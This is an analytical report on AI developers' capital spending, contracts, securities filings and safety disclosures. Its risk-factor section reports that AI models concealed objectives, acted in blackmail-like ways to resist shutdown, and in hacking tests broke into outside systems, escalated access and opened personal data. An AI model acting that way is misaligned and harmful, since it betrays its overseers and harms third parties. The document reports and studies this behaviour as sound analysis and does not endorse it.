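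Even the lower figure may understate what executives expect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if growth falls short. If so, Anthropic thinks it has roughly a 90% chance of doing better than that scenario.

Suppliers share some of the risk. In the April 2026 deal in which Anthropic promised to spend with Amazon, Amazon also agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic. This makes the contract weaker evidence of Anthropic's expectations, because some of the money at stake comes from Amazon, which gains a large customer by investing.

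### What a chip purchase implies about demand

To see how much revenue a company needs to justify buying chips, suppose it spends $100 billion on chips it expects to use for five years.

1. Accountants spread the cost over the chips' life, a charge called depreciation. Here it comes to $100 billion ÷ 5, or $20 billion a year.
2. Suppose the company wants a gross margin of 50%, which means that the direct costs of what it sells use up half of its revenue.
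3. If depreciation is the only direct cost, $20 billion must be half of revenue, so the company needs sales of $40 billion a year, or $200 billion over the life of the chips.

A company that spends *C* on equipment that lasts *L* years and aims for a gross margin of *m* needs yearly revenue of *C* ÷ (*L* × (1 − *m*)), if it has no other costs. For example, a company that spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years and aims for a 50% margin needs $40 billion a year. If the equipment lasts six years, it needs about $33 billion. If the equipment lasts five years and the company also spends $10 billion a year on electricity and staff, it needs $60 billion.

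About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment with useful lives of around six years, and 35% went on data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If the whole $51.4 billion had been split this way, depreciation would be $6 billion to $8 billion a year, and a 50% margin would require $12 billion to $16 billion of extra yearly revenue. Four such quarters would require $48 billion to $65 billion. Alphabet's revenue grew by a little over $50 billion in 2025, so it could pay for a year of this spending by growing at about its current pace.

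The calculation leaves out chips used to train new models, because accountants treat training as research, not as a cost of sales. This omission matters a great deal for a frontier developer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. A company that spends four times as much on future models as on running its current ones must think the future models will be worth far more, but it needn't think they will match human researchers.

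Depreciation also depends on how long a company expects its chips to be useful, but this assumption is a poor measure of the company's timelines. Companies that expect rapid progress might assume shorter lives, yet Amazon and Meta moved in opposite directions with access to much the same information. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI. In the same month, Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years, which reduced its reported costs.

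Large chip purchases rule out that a company expects demand for AI to stagnate soon, but they do not reveal when it expects human-level AI, because it would buy the chips under several different forecasts. Suppose a company would spend this much with 90% probability if its executives expected human-level AI by 2030, and with 60% probability if they expected only strong growth in sales of coding tools, chatbots and cloud services. An observer who starts out thinking the two forecasts equally likely should raise the probability of the first from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones give a similarly small shift.

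### Other reasons to spend

Ordinary demand for cloud computing explains a good deal of this spending. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reported strong cloud growth at both companies in the latest quarter. Amazon told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years and reach a trillion dollars of yearly revenue within five to ten years. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, argued that customers who buy AI services also buy more ordinary storage and computing. SpaceX earns rent from a competitor on some of its AI capital spending. Its prospectus, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), describes training its own model, Grok 5, in one of its data centres while renting capacity there and at a sister site to outside customers such as Anthropic.

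Order backlogs, the value of contracts that customers have signed but suppliers have yet to fulfil, do not settle the matter, because many of the customers are themselves AI developers. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that about 45% of its $625 billion backlog came from OpenAI. Anthropic's $276 billion of commitments is now part of the backlogs of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Alphabet also reported $924 billion of purchase commitments of its own and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun.

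The people and businesses that use the models, at the end of this chain, have committed to very little future spending. Kahn reports that Anthropic's own backlog was about $10.8 billion in June 2026. Usage fees from businesses made up roughly 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year, and many customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice. The cloud companies' backlogs therefore partly reflect the forecasts of a few developers and cannot independently confirm them.

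Companies buy computing capacity so early because they fear falling behind. Amodei has said that a developer with too little capacity could lose customers to rivals, while one with too much might be unable to pay for it. Anthropic's third-quarter results show what a shortage costs. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing bought on short contracts, which cost significantly more than long ones. Paying extra for immediate capacity shows that a company is short of it now, but not what the company expects by 2030. The fear of falling behind also makes each of the four companies' spending plans partly a reaction to the others, so the plans are not independent forecasts.

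Contracts that run to 2045 suggest that buyers are confident demand will last, or that suppliers refuse to build without a guarantee. A company acting only out of fear would prefer terms like SpaceX's original ones, which allowed an exit after 90 days. Long contracts are also an odd choice for a buyer sure that AI will transform the economy within three years, because that buyer would have little idea what computing power will be worth in the 2040s.

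Tax rules are the weakest explanation for the spending. Since July 2025, US law has let companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they start using it. At the federal rate of 21%, a company that buys $100 billion of chips saves $21 billion in tax at once. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the same savings would be worth about $18 billion today, assuming a cost of capital of 8% a year. The faster deduction is therefore worth about 3% of the chips' price. That might persuade a company to buy in December instead of January, but not to double its spending. Alphabet's capex also rose by more than half in 2024, even though the first-year deduction for equipment shrank from 80% to 60% that year.

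### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Statements about AI that speeds up AI research bear more directly on timelines than any spending figure. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models would build their successors. Besides its warning about needing self-improving AI, the prospectus includes a statement that readers can check against a definition.

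The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out two ways to reach the policy's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company says that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that a single year brings the improvement that would normally take two. Three further conditions apply to the doubling:

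- The new pace must be compared both with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the gain, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of AI progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If engineers wrote code twice as fast but waited just as long for chips to run their experiments, their models would improve less than twice as fast.

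Anthropic changed its account of the threshold twice in 15 days. In its original filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, and that it based this judgement on its general pace of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. It also deleted a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

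The policy allows for this, since the threshold applies when the company either observes or expects a doubling. Anthropic argues that benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waited for the scores would make its safety decisions too late. A company can also expect its next few models to be fast enough while thinking that no existing model is, so the 10 November filing is consistent with the document Anthropic published a day earlier alongside Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

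Outsiders can't check an expectation. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. It also made the determination eight days before it priced its shares, when a warning to investors could also advertise its technology. But the determination burdens Anthropic too, because reaching the threshold brings further duties under its own plans, such as recording critical development work and using AI to watch both staff and models for threatening behaviour.

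### METR's estimate, and what Anthropic removed

Five days before the last amendment, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate that didn't rely on Anthropic's judgement alone. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

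METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

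The estimate depends heavily on the method and data used. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this restriction when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago.

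METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but called that figure substantially uncertain. The data are consistent with Anthropic's pace now being either 2.0 or 1.4 times the old one. If it is 2.0 times, AI would add about 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. If it is 1.4 times, AI would add only about 0.3 times the old pace, and Anthropic would be well short of its threshold.

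Anthropic had already given the public a less alarming account in its August risk report, which said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" was literally true, but it would have left most readers with a lower number in mind. METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers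 involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic told METR it was withholding information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and the same concern about competitors makes executives evasive about products on earnings calls. But readers would need the forecasts to judge a threshold that Anthropic says it met based on expectation. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Outsiders therefore know that a group with no shares to sell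 saw the evidence and broadly agreed about the pace, though METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Knowing that progress has sped up isn't enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because we also need to know how much progress is left. Doubling the rate would cut a ten-year wait to five years, or a four-year wait to two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates further and suggests that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year off, noting that METR saw no clear bottleneck. That is possible, but it assumes that what holds for well-specified tasks will also hold for vaguer work, such as choosing which questions to research. METR's benchmarks were not designed to measure that.

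### Human-level AI in contracts and on earnings calls

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a contract in which large sums depended on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI at or above human level. The original contract excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and let OpenAI's board decide when it had arrived. According to press reports in late 2024, the companies had also agreed to define AGI as a system capable of earning about $100 billion in profit.

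When they renegotiated in October 2025, the parties moved the decision to outsiders. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Several terms depended on the result:

| Term | How long it would last |
|---|---|
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft may use OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first |
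| Microsoft's cloud is the only host for OpenAI's services to software developers | Until AGI |
| Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI |

OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which explains why they agreed to a panel. The contract showed that both sides took the possibility of AGI before the early 2030s seriously enough to negotiate how to divide the consequences. The years 2030 and 2032 reflect bargaining strength as well as beliefs, and each side wanted protection against being wrong, so the dates were not forecasts.

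In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a fixed cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Microsoft's licence, which runs until 2032, is no longer exclusive. The change removed the main incentive to argue over whether AGI had arrived, and also the best public example of a contract in which two well-informed companies had money at stake on that question.

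Executives at the other companies seldom raise the subject with shareholders. Fitzgerald, who counts uses of the word "superintelligence" on earnings calls, found none at Amazon or Alphabet in the third quarter of 2026. Meta has been the exception. On its July 2025 call, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way and told investors it was now in sight. He also reported the first signs that Meta's systems were slowly improving themselves.

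Three months later he connected this belief to Meta's spending. He said estimates of when superintelligence would arrive ranged from a few years to seven or more, and Meta would build early to be ready for the most optimistic case. If progress took longer, the company would use the extra computers for its advertising and social media business, and in the worst case it would slow construction until it needed the capacity it already had. By October 2026 Meta was discussing AI with investors in more conventional terms, saying that its Muse family of AI models was expensive to run and that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

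## What do the risk-factor sections say about dangerous AI?

Mark Zuckerberg presented superintelligence to Meta's investors as worth building early, but companies write about the dangers of AI in the risk-factor sections of their filings. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote 69,800 words of risk factors. Facebook, now Meta, wrote 15,600 for its 2012 listing.

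According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus and 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, or 28% and about 15%. Some of that gap has nothing to do with dangerous AI. Anthropic also spends pages on ordinary hazards such as losing key staff, and on more unusual ones such as its dispute with the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation. Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers and is not a frontier AI developer, wrote 50,400 words of risk factors for its listing. Length is therefore a poor guide, and the comparison has to rest on what each company warns about.

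### Anthropic on its own models

The sentence that drew the most attention concerns human extinction. Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives the full wording, including that condition. Elsewhere, Anthropic concedes that its own safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them before. Readers have to connect the two passages to see that Anthropic doesn't claim to meet its own condition.

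Several other warnings concern misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. A misaligned model in that position could undermine the work meant to detect it or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

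Mills picks out two more warnings of this kind. One is that models may work on their own too fast for human reviewers to keep up. The other is that AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down.

Anthropic reports some of this as fact. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. In one case a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. That finding depends on its monitoring, which it says is getting harder. It also says its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help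 people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic warns that the costs of a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so victims would bear any losses that Anthropic's insurance and assets couldn't cover.

Anthropic also connects danger to competition. It tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The consequences it lists are all harms to Anthropic: safety incidents, intervention by regulators, and damage to its reputation and business.

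### SpaceX on Grok

SpaceX describes a different sort of danger, harmful output from its chatbot, Grok, which has settings called "Spicy" and "Unhinged". MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) quotes the company's list of what Spicy mode might produce, which includes explicit content, misinformation, nonconsensual or exploitative imagery and copyright infringement. SpaceX also says it faces regulatory risk under the EU's AI Act and the AI safety laws of California and New York.

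According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, SpaceX disclosed allegations that people had used its AI to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualised images of children. SpaceX warned that official inquiries could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". One group of researchers estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images. xAI announced curbs in January 2026, but Reuters found in February that Grok would still make such images even after users said the people shown had not consented.

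Anthropic's warnings are mostly about what its models might do against its wishes, while SpaceX's are about Spicy mode, a chatbot setting it chooses to sell. A company can withdraw a setting, but it can't eliminate the possibility that a model hides its objectives. Investors can therefore see that SpaceX offers Spicy mode even though it expects the feature to attract lawsuits and regulators, which tells them more about the company's priorities than a general statement about catastrophe would have.

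### The largest companies' annual reports

Anthropic's and SpaceX's prospectuses are new, but Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have been writing about AI in annual reports for years. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) read the AI passages in 50 companies' reports for 2024. The 50 included the ten largest American technology companies, these four among them. Two researchers independently sorted 444 sentences by type of risk and agreed 82% to 95.5% of the time, depending on the category.

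The technology companies averaged 17 sentences on legal risk and 11 on competition, compared with eight on harm to society. They tended to blame this harm on others, such as customers who misuse a model or suppliers of faulty data. Meta, for example, wrote that it might lack insight into how third parties use AI. When the companies discussed their own systems, they usually described only hypothetical cases. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities or the risks of many AI systems interacting.

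That absence is limited evidence. The researchers collected only sentences that contained a term from their list, such as "machine learning", so they could have missed a danger described in other words. Each of the four companies has also filed at least one more annual report since. Nor does the omission mean that nobody at these companies was worried, since by February 2025 all four had published policies on what to do if a model could help people build biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks, though their lawyers evidently did not think the annual report needed to tell shareholders about these dangers.

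Microsoft's filings show how these warnings can expand over time. In 2018 the company added a separate risk factor for AI, which cautioned that "AI algorithms may be flawed", that data might be biased and that controversial uses could hurt its reputation. By 2022 it had added that poor practices could harm individuals or society. In 2023, after building OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, it warned that AI-generated content might be offensive or illegal, and cited proposed European legislation. In 2024 it cited existing copyright claims and the EU's AI Act.

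Companies made most of these additions after the problems were already public. Microsoft's risk factors described generative AI's troubles at about the same time as newspapers did, or later. Anthropic moved faster, rewriting its warning about accelerating research twice in 15 days, but it was selling shares at the time, when an outdated warning could cost the company the most.

### Counting the warnings

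Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched for AI terms in the risk sections of more than 30,000 annual reports, which over 7,000 US companies filed for the years 2020 to 2024. They read 385 random matches to check the search, and all but two were about AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% to 43%, mostly after 2022. By 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, which suggests that many of them sold little AI.

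A count of mentions can't distinguish a serious warning from a token one. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, tried to separate them in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Their method had three steps:

1. A keyword filter pulled out 24,189 passages that mentioned AI.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled each passage, for example as describing a risk, a use of AI or a past harm.
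3. The model then graded the risk passages as boilerplate, moderate or substantive.

A substantive passage had to explain how the harm would come about and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" would count as moderate. To reach substantive, a company would have to write, for example, that it had set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a given date.

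In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020, but only 4.3% did so substantively. Among reports that mentioned the risk, the substantive share has stayed near 10% since 2023, even as mentions have become more common. About a tenth were pure boilerplate, and most named a plausible problem without discussing it further.

The grading is rough. Jaworski and Sutton checked their labels against 474 passages that only one person had annotated. The model caught 97% of the real risk passages, but about one in five of those it flagged were not about risk. The line between moderate and substantive is even harder to draw. But the gap between 41% and 4% is large enough that it would remain even with considerable error.

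The model tagged only nine passages in the whole collection as describing a past AI incident. The researchers read all nine and confirmed five, from four reports. Companies presumably had more incidents than that and reported them elsewhere or not at all.

Surveys of large US companies show the same growth. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that 12% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72% in 2025. Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, gives 58% for 2024. The Conference Board's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* used data up to December and put the 2025 share at 83%. Few of these companies file between August and December, so the researchers may also have changed how they count. The Autonomy Institute, cited in Stanford Law School's *Material by Design*, found that 380 of 503 filings in 2025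 had added or expanded AI risk text.

| Who counted | What they read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Over 30,000 US annual reports, 2020–2024 | AI risk mentions rose from 4% to 43% |
| Jaworski and Sutton | 9,821 UK annual reports, 2020–2026 | Mentions rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, when 4.3% were substantive |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 annual reports | 12% in 2023, 58% in 2024, 72% by August 2025 |
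| Autonomy Institute | 503 S&P 500 annual reports in 2025 | 76% added or deepened AI risk text |

The surveys differ on which AI risks companies discuss most. Reputational damage ranks first in the Conference Board's figures, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it the least discussed of their four types. This is probably because the Conference Board counts privacy failures, biased output and false answers as reputational risks, while the Maastricht researchers count them as harms to society.

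### The dispute over Anthropic's candour

Mills calls Anthropic's prospectus "unusually candid", which is fair compared with the UK reports. Only four of those 9,821 reports described a real AI incident. Anthropic described several, in enough detail to embarrass a company that sells to security-conscious businesses.

Legal risk, as well as candour, could explain these disclosures. A company can be sued for presenting something as a mere possibility after it has happened, as Alphabet was over the Google+ flaw. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to report the break-ins, whether or not its executives wanted to. Leaving out the risk of extinction would also have been risky. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and any plaintiff's lawyer could have quoted him if the company had sold shares without mentioning the subject.

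Mowshowitz thinks the filing is less frank than it looks, because Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Amodei's public remarks support this view. Ortutay reports that Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. A month later, the prospectus referred to concerns raised by unnamed people, in a sentence that gave no probability or date.

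This gap doesn't show Anthropic's motive. The company may have toned things down to reassure buyers, but a lawyer unconcerned with the share price would also have removed the numbers, because the safe harbor for forecasts doesn't cover an IPO.

Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic understates what it would give up for safety. He reads the company as refusing to adopt its *Pacing the Frontier* proposals alone. It will accept outside evaluators embedded in its offices, but it wants the other proposals to apply to the whole industry. If he is right that Anthropic would sacrifice more than it admits, shareholders may be surprised.

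The prospectus does describe one sacrifice Anthropic has already made. The company refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could damage its reputation however it ends. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's reading, because the company had to disclose a loss it had already suffered but could stay vague about future ones.

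Other critics care less about tone, since warnings don't oblige a company to do anything. Reuters pointed out about SpaceX's list that companies don't necessarily expect the risks they name to occur. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the warnings are also addressed to the wrong people, covering how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but not how it could harm everyone else. He notes that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using.

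Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", recording who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He has an interest in the proposal because he runs a register of 103 AI harms that such a statement could draw on. The cases he picks from the register, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people, also did not involve Anthropic's products. His general point holds despite both objections, because the materiality test covers only what matters to investors.

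If warnings had no downside, however, every developer would give the same ones, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon don't. Chakravorti himself quotes Anthropic telling investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If Anthropic's prospectus predicted a disaster, shareholders who sued over it would have a weaker case, but people injured in the disaster would have a stronger one, because the prediction helps show that Anthropic knew of the danger. More exact warnings are more useful to injured people, so a developer takes a real legal risk when it writes that its models have broken into outside systems.

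The warning about extinction does Anthropic little harm. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would word it. Extinction would wipe out every company's shares, so an investor who fears it has no reason to prefer Alphabet to Anthropic, and no victims would be left to sue. A disaster that killed thousands of people and led to claims against Anthropic alone would hurt its shares more than its competitors'. The passage about uninsurable harm, which got less attention, is therefore the better evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously.

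## Can investors find out how much is spent on safety?

No frontier AI developer appears to have published its total safety spending in a securities filing. Safety spending here means the money, staff and computing power that go into finding, reducing or monitoring harms from the developer's models. Anthropic gave investors 93 pages on what could go wrong, but they can't look up how much it spends on preventing it. The figures that journalists took from its prospectus separate computing for research from computing for customers, but they don't separate safety research from research on making models more capable.

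SpaceX discloses even less. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report for the quarter to September, opens with a long list of subjects the company makes forecasts about. The list includes Starship launches, chips and power for data centres, and a possible combination with Tesla, but not the safety of its AI.

### Where the money would appear

US companies sort most of their costs by function, and safety work cuts across the functions.

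| Safety work | Where the cost would probably go |
|---|---|
| Research on misalignment, tests before release | Research and development |
| Software that screens customers' requests, monitoring of live use | Cost of revenue |
| Compliance lawyers, policy staff, fees to outside auditors | General and administrative |
| People who review reported content | Varies (Facebook used marketing and sales) |

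The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, requires companies to disclose their total research and development expense. It doesn't require them to break that total down by purpose, so an AI developer doesn't have to disclose how much it spent on alignment.

A new FASB rule will require companies to break down their expenses, starting with annual reports for 2027, which most will publish in early 2028. A note to the accounts will have to show how much of each expense line went on employees' pay, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets and purchases of inventory. Companies need only describe the remainder in words. Investors will learn how much of a developer's research budget goes on pay, but not what the researchers work on. They may learn least about Anthropic, because it rents most of its computing power and cloud bills will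 mostly fall into the remainder.

Another rule could incidentally require a company to disclose its safety spending. Companies must disclose each business segment's significant expenses if they regularly report those expenses to their top decision-maker. Since the 2024 annual reports, this has also applied to companies with only one segment. If Anthropic's chief executive regularly received a safety total as part of the profit figures, and the total was significant, the company might have to publish it. A company could avoid this by leaving the total out of its reports to the chief executive.

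Companies can also disclose more by changing how they organise their accounts. When Meta began reporting Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, as a separate segment in early 2022, investors learned that the division had lost $10.2 billion in 2021. Safety spending would be harder to separate because safety staff often work on the same models as everyone else, while Reality Labs has its own products and managers.

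Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Delaware law therefore also requires it to send stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted that purpose, including factual information measured against standards the board has chosen. The directors could choose safety spending as one of those standards, but they don't have to.

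### What counts as safety

Even a company willing to disclose its safety spending would struggle to calculate it. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments groups together tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, research on whether models could do AI research on their own, and work with experts to find weaknesses in how its models handle particular policy topics. These activities address very different harms, and some also improve the product.

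A Fortune profile of Dario Amodei covered the commercial side of safety under the heading "Safety leads to sales". Businesses want models that follow instructions, don't invent facts and resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack the model that reads it. Anthropic studies all of these problems and could reasonably call the work safety research, but it would have to do much of it even if nobody there worried about catastrophe.

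Suppose a developer spends $100 million on preventing catastrophes and $400 million on making its models reliable for customers. The next year it spends $80 million and $620 million. Its total safety spending has risen by 40%, from $500 million to $700 million, but its spending on preventing catastrophes has fallen by 20%.

The two kinds of work overlap. A model that ignores hidden instructions is harder for a criminal to hijack, and a technique for explaining wrong answers might also expose a model that conceals its aims. An accountant has no principled way to divide the cost of one training run that makes a model both more useful and less likely to help with weapons.

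Spending can also fall because safety has improved. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for help with dangerous weapons, and found that they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A year later it reported that a new design added only about 1% and let fewer attacks through. On Anthropic's $2.4 billion bill for serving customers in the first half of 2026, the older design would cost about $570 million and the newer one about $24 million. An investor who saw only those totals could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had nearly stopped this work.

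These problems make a single total misleading, but they don't justify disclosing nothing. Under SEC guidance from 2020, companies that publish their own performance measures should define them, explain the calculation and disclose any change in method. A developer could follow it by reporting spending on catastrophic-risk work separately and keeping the same definition each year, which would at least let investors see a trend.

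### Substitutes for a figure

Listed companies must describe their workforce where it is material, including how many people they employ, but needn't say how many work on safety. Even that number would be a rough measure, since it wouldn't show whether safety staff can delay a release. Companies may also leave out departures that investors would care about. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, told the SEC that SpaceX's prospectus did not mention the exodus of xAI's co-founders after the February merger. The group wrote on 16 June, four days after the shares started trading.

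In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received its 20%. OpenAI was private and made the promise in a blog post, so no auditor or regulator was checking it. Because the promise covered only computing power secured by mid-2023, keeping it would have taken just 2% of OpenAI's total if its capacity had later grown tenfold.

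The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten human survival. The grades cover things that spending figures wouldn't show, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers. But the panel relies heavily on what companies publish or report in a survey, so a developer can improve its grade by disclosing more without spending more.

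Accounting rules are much stricter about expected legal losses, which a company must record once they are probable and it can reasonably estimate them. SpaceX told investors in May that it had set aside about $530 million on this basis. *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary of the case, links the money to sexualised images made by Grok. That is only partly right, because *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) describes a mixture of disputes, including privacy claims in California and patent cases in Texas.

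By August the provision had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). A provision falls when a company pays claims or lowers its estimate, and neither would mean that Grok had become safer. The figure may also understate future losses. If a company can estimate only a range of losses, and no amount within it is more likely than the others, it records the lowest. It records nothing for losses that are possible but not probable, or for victims who never sue.

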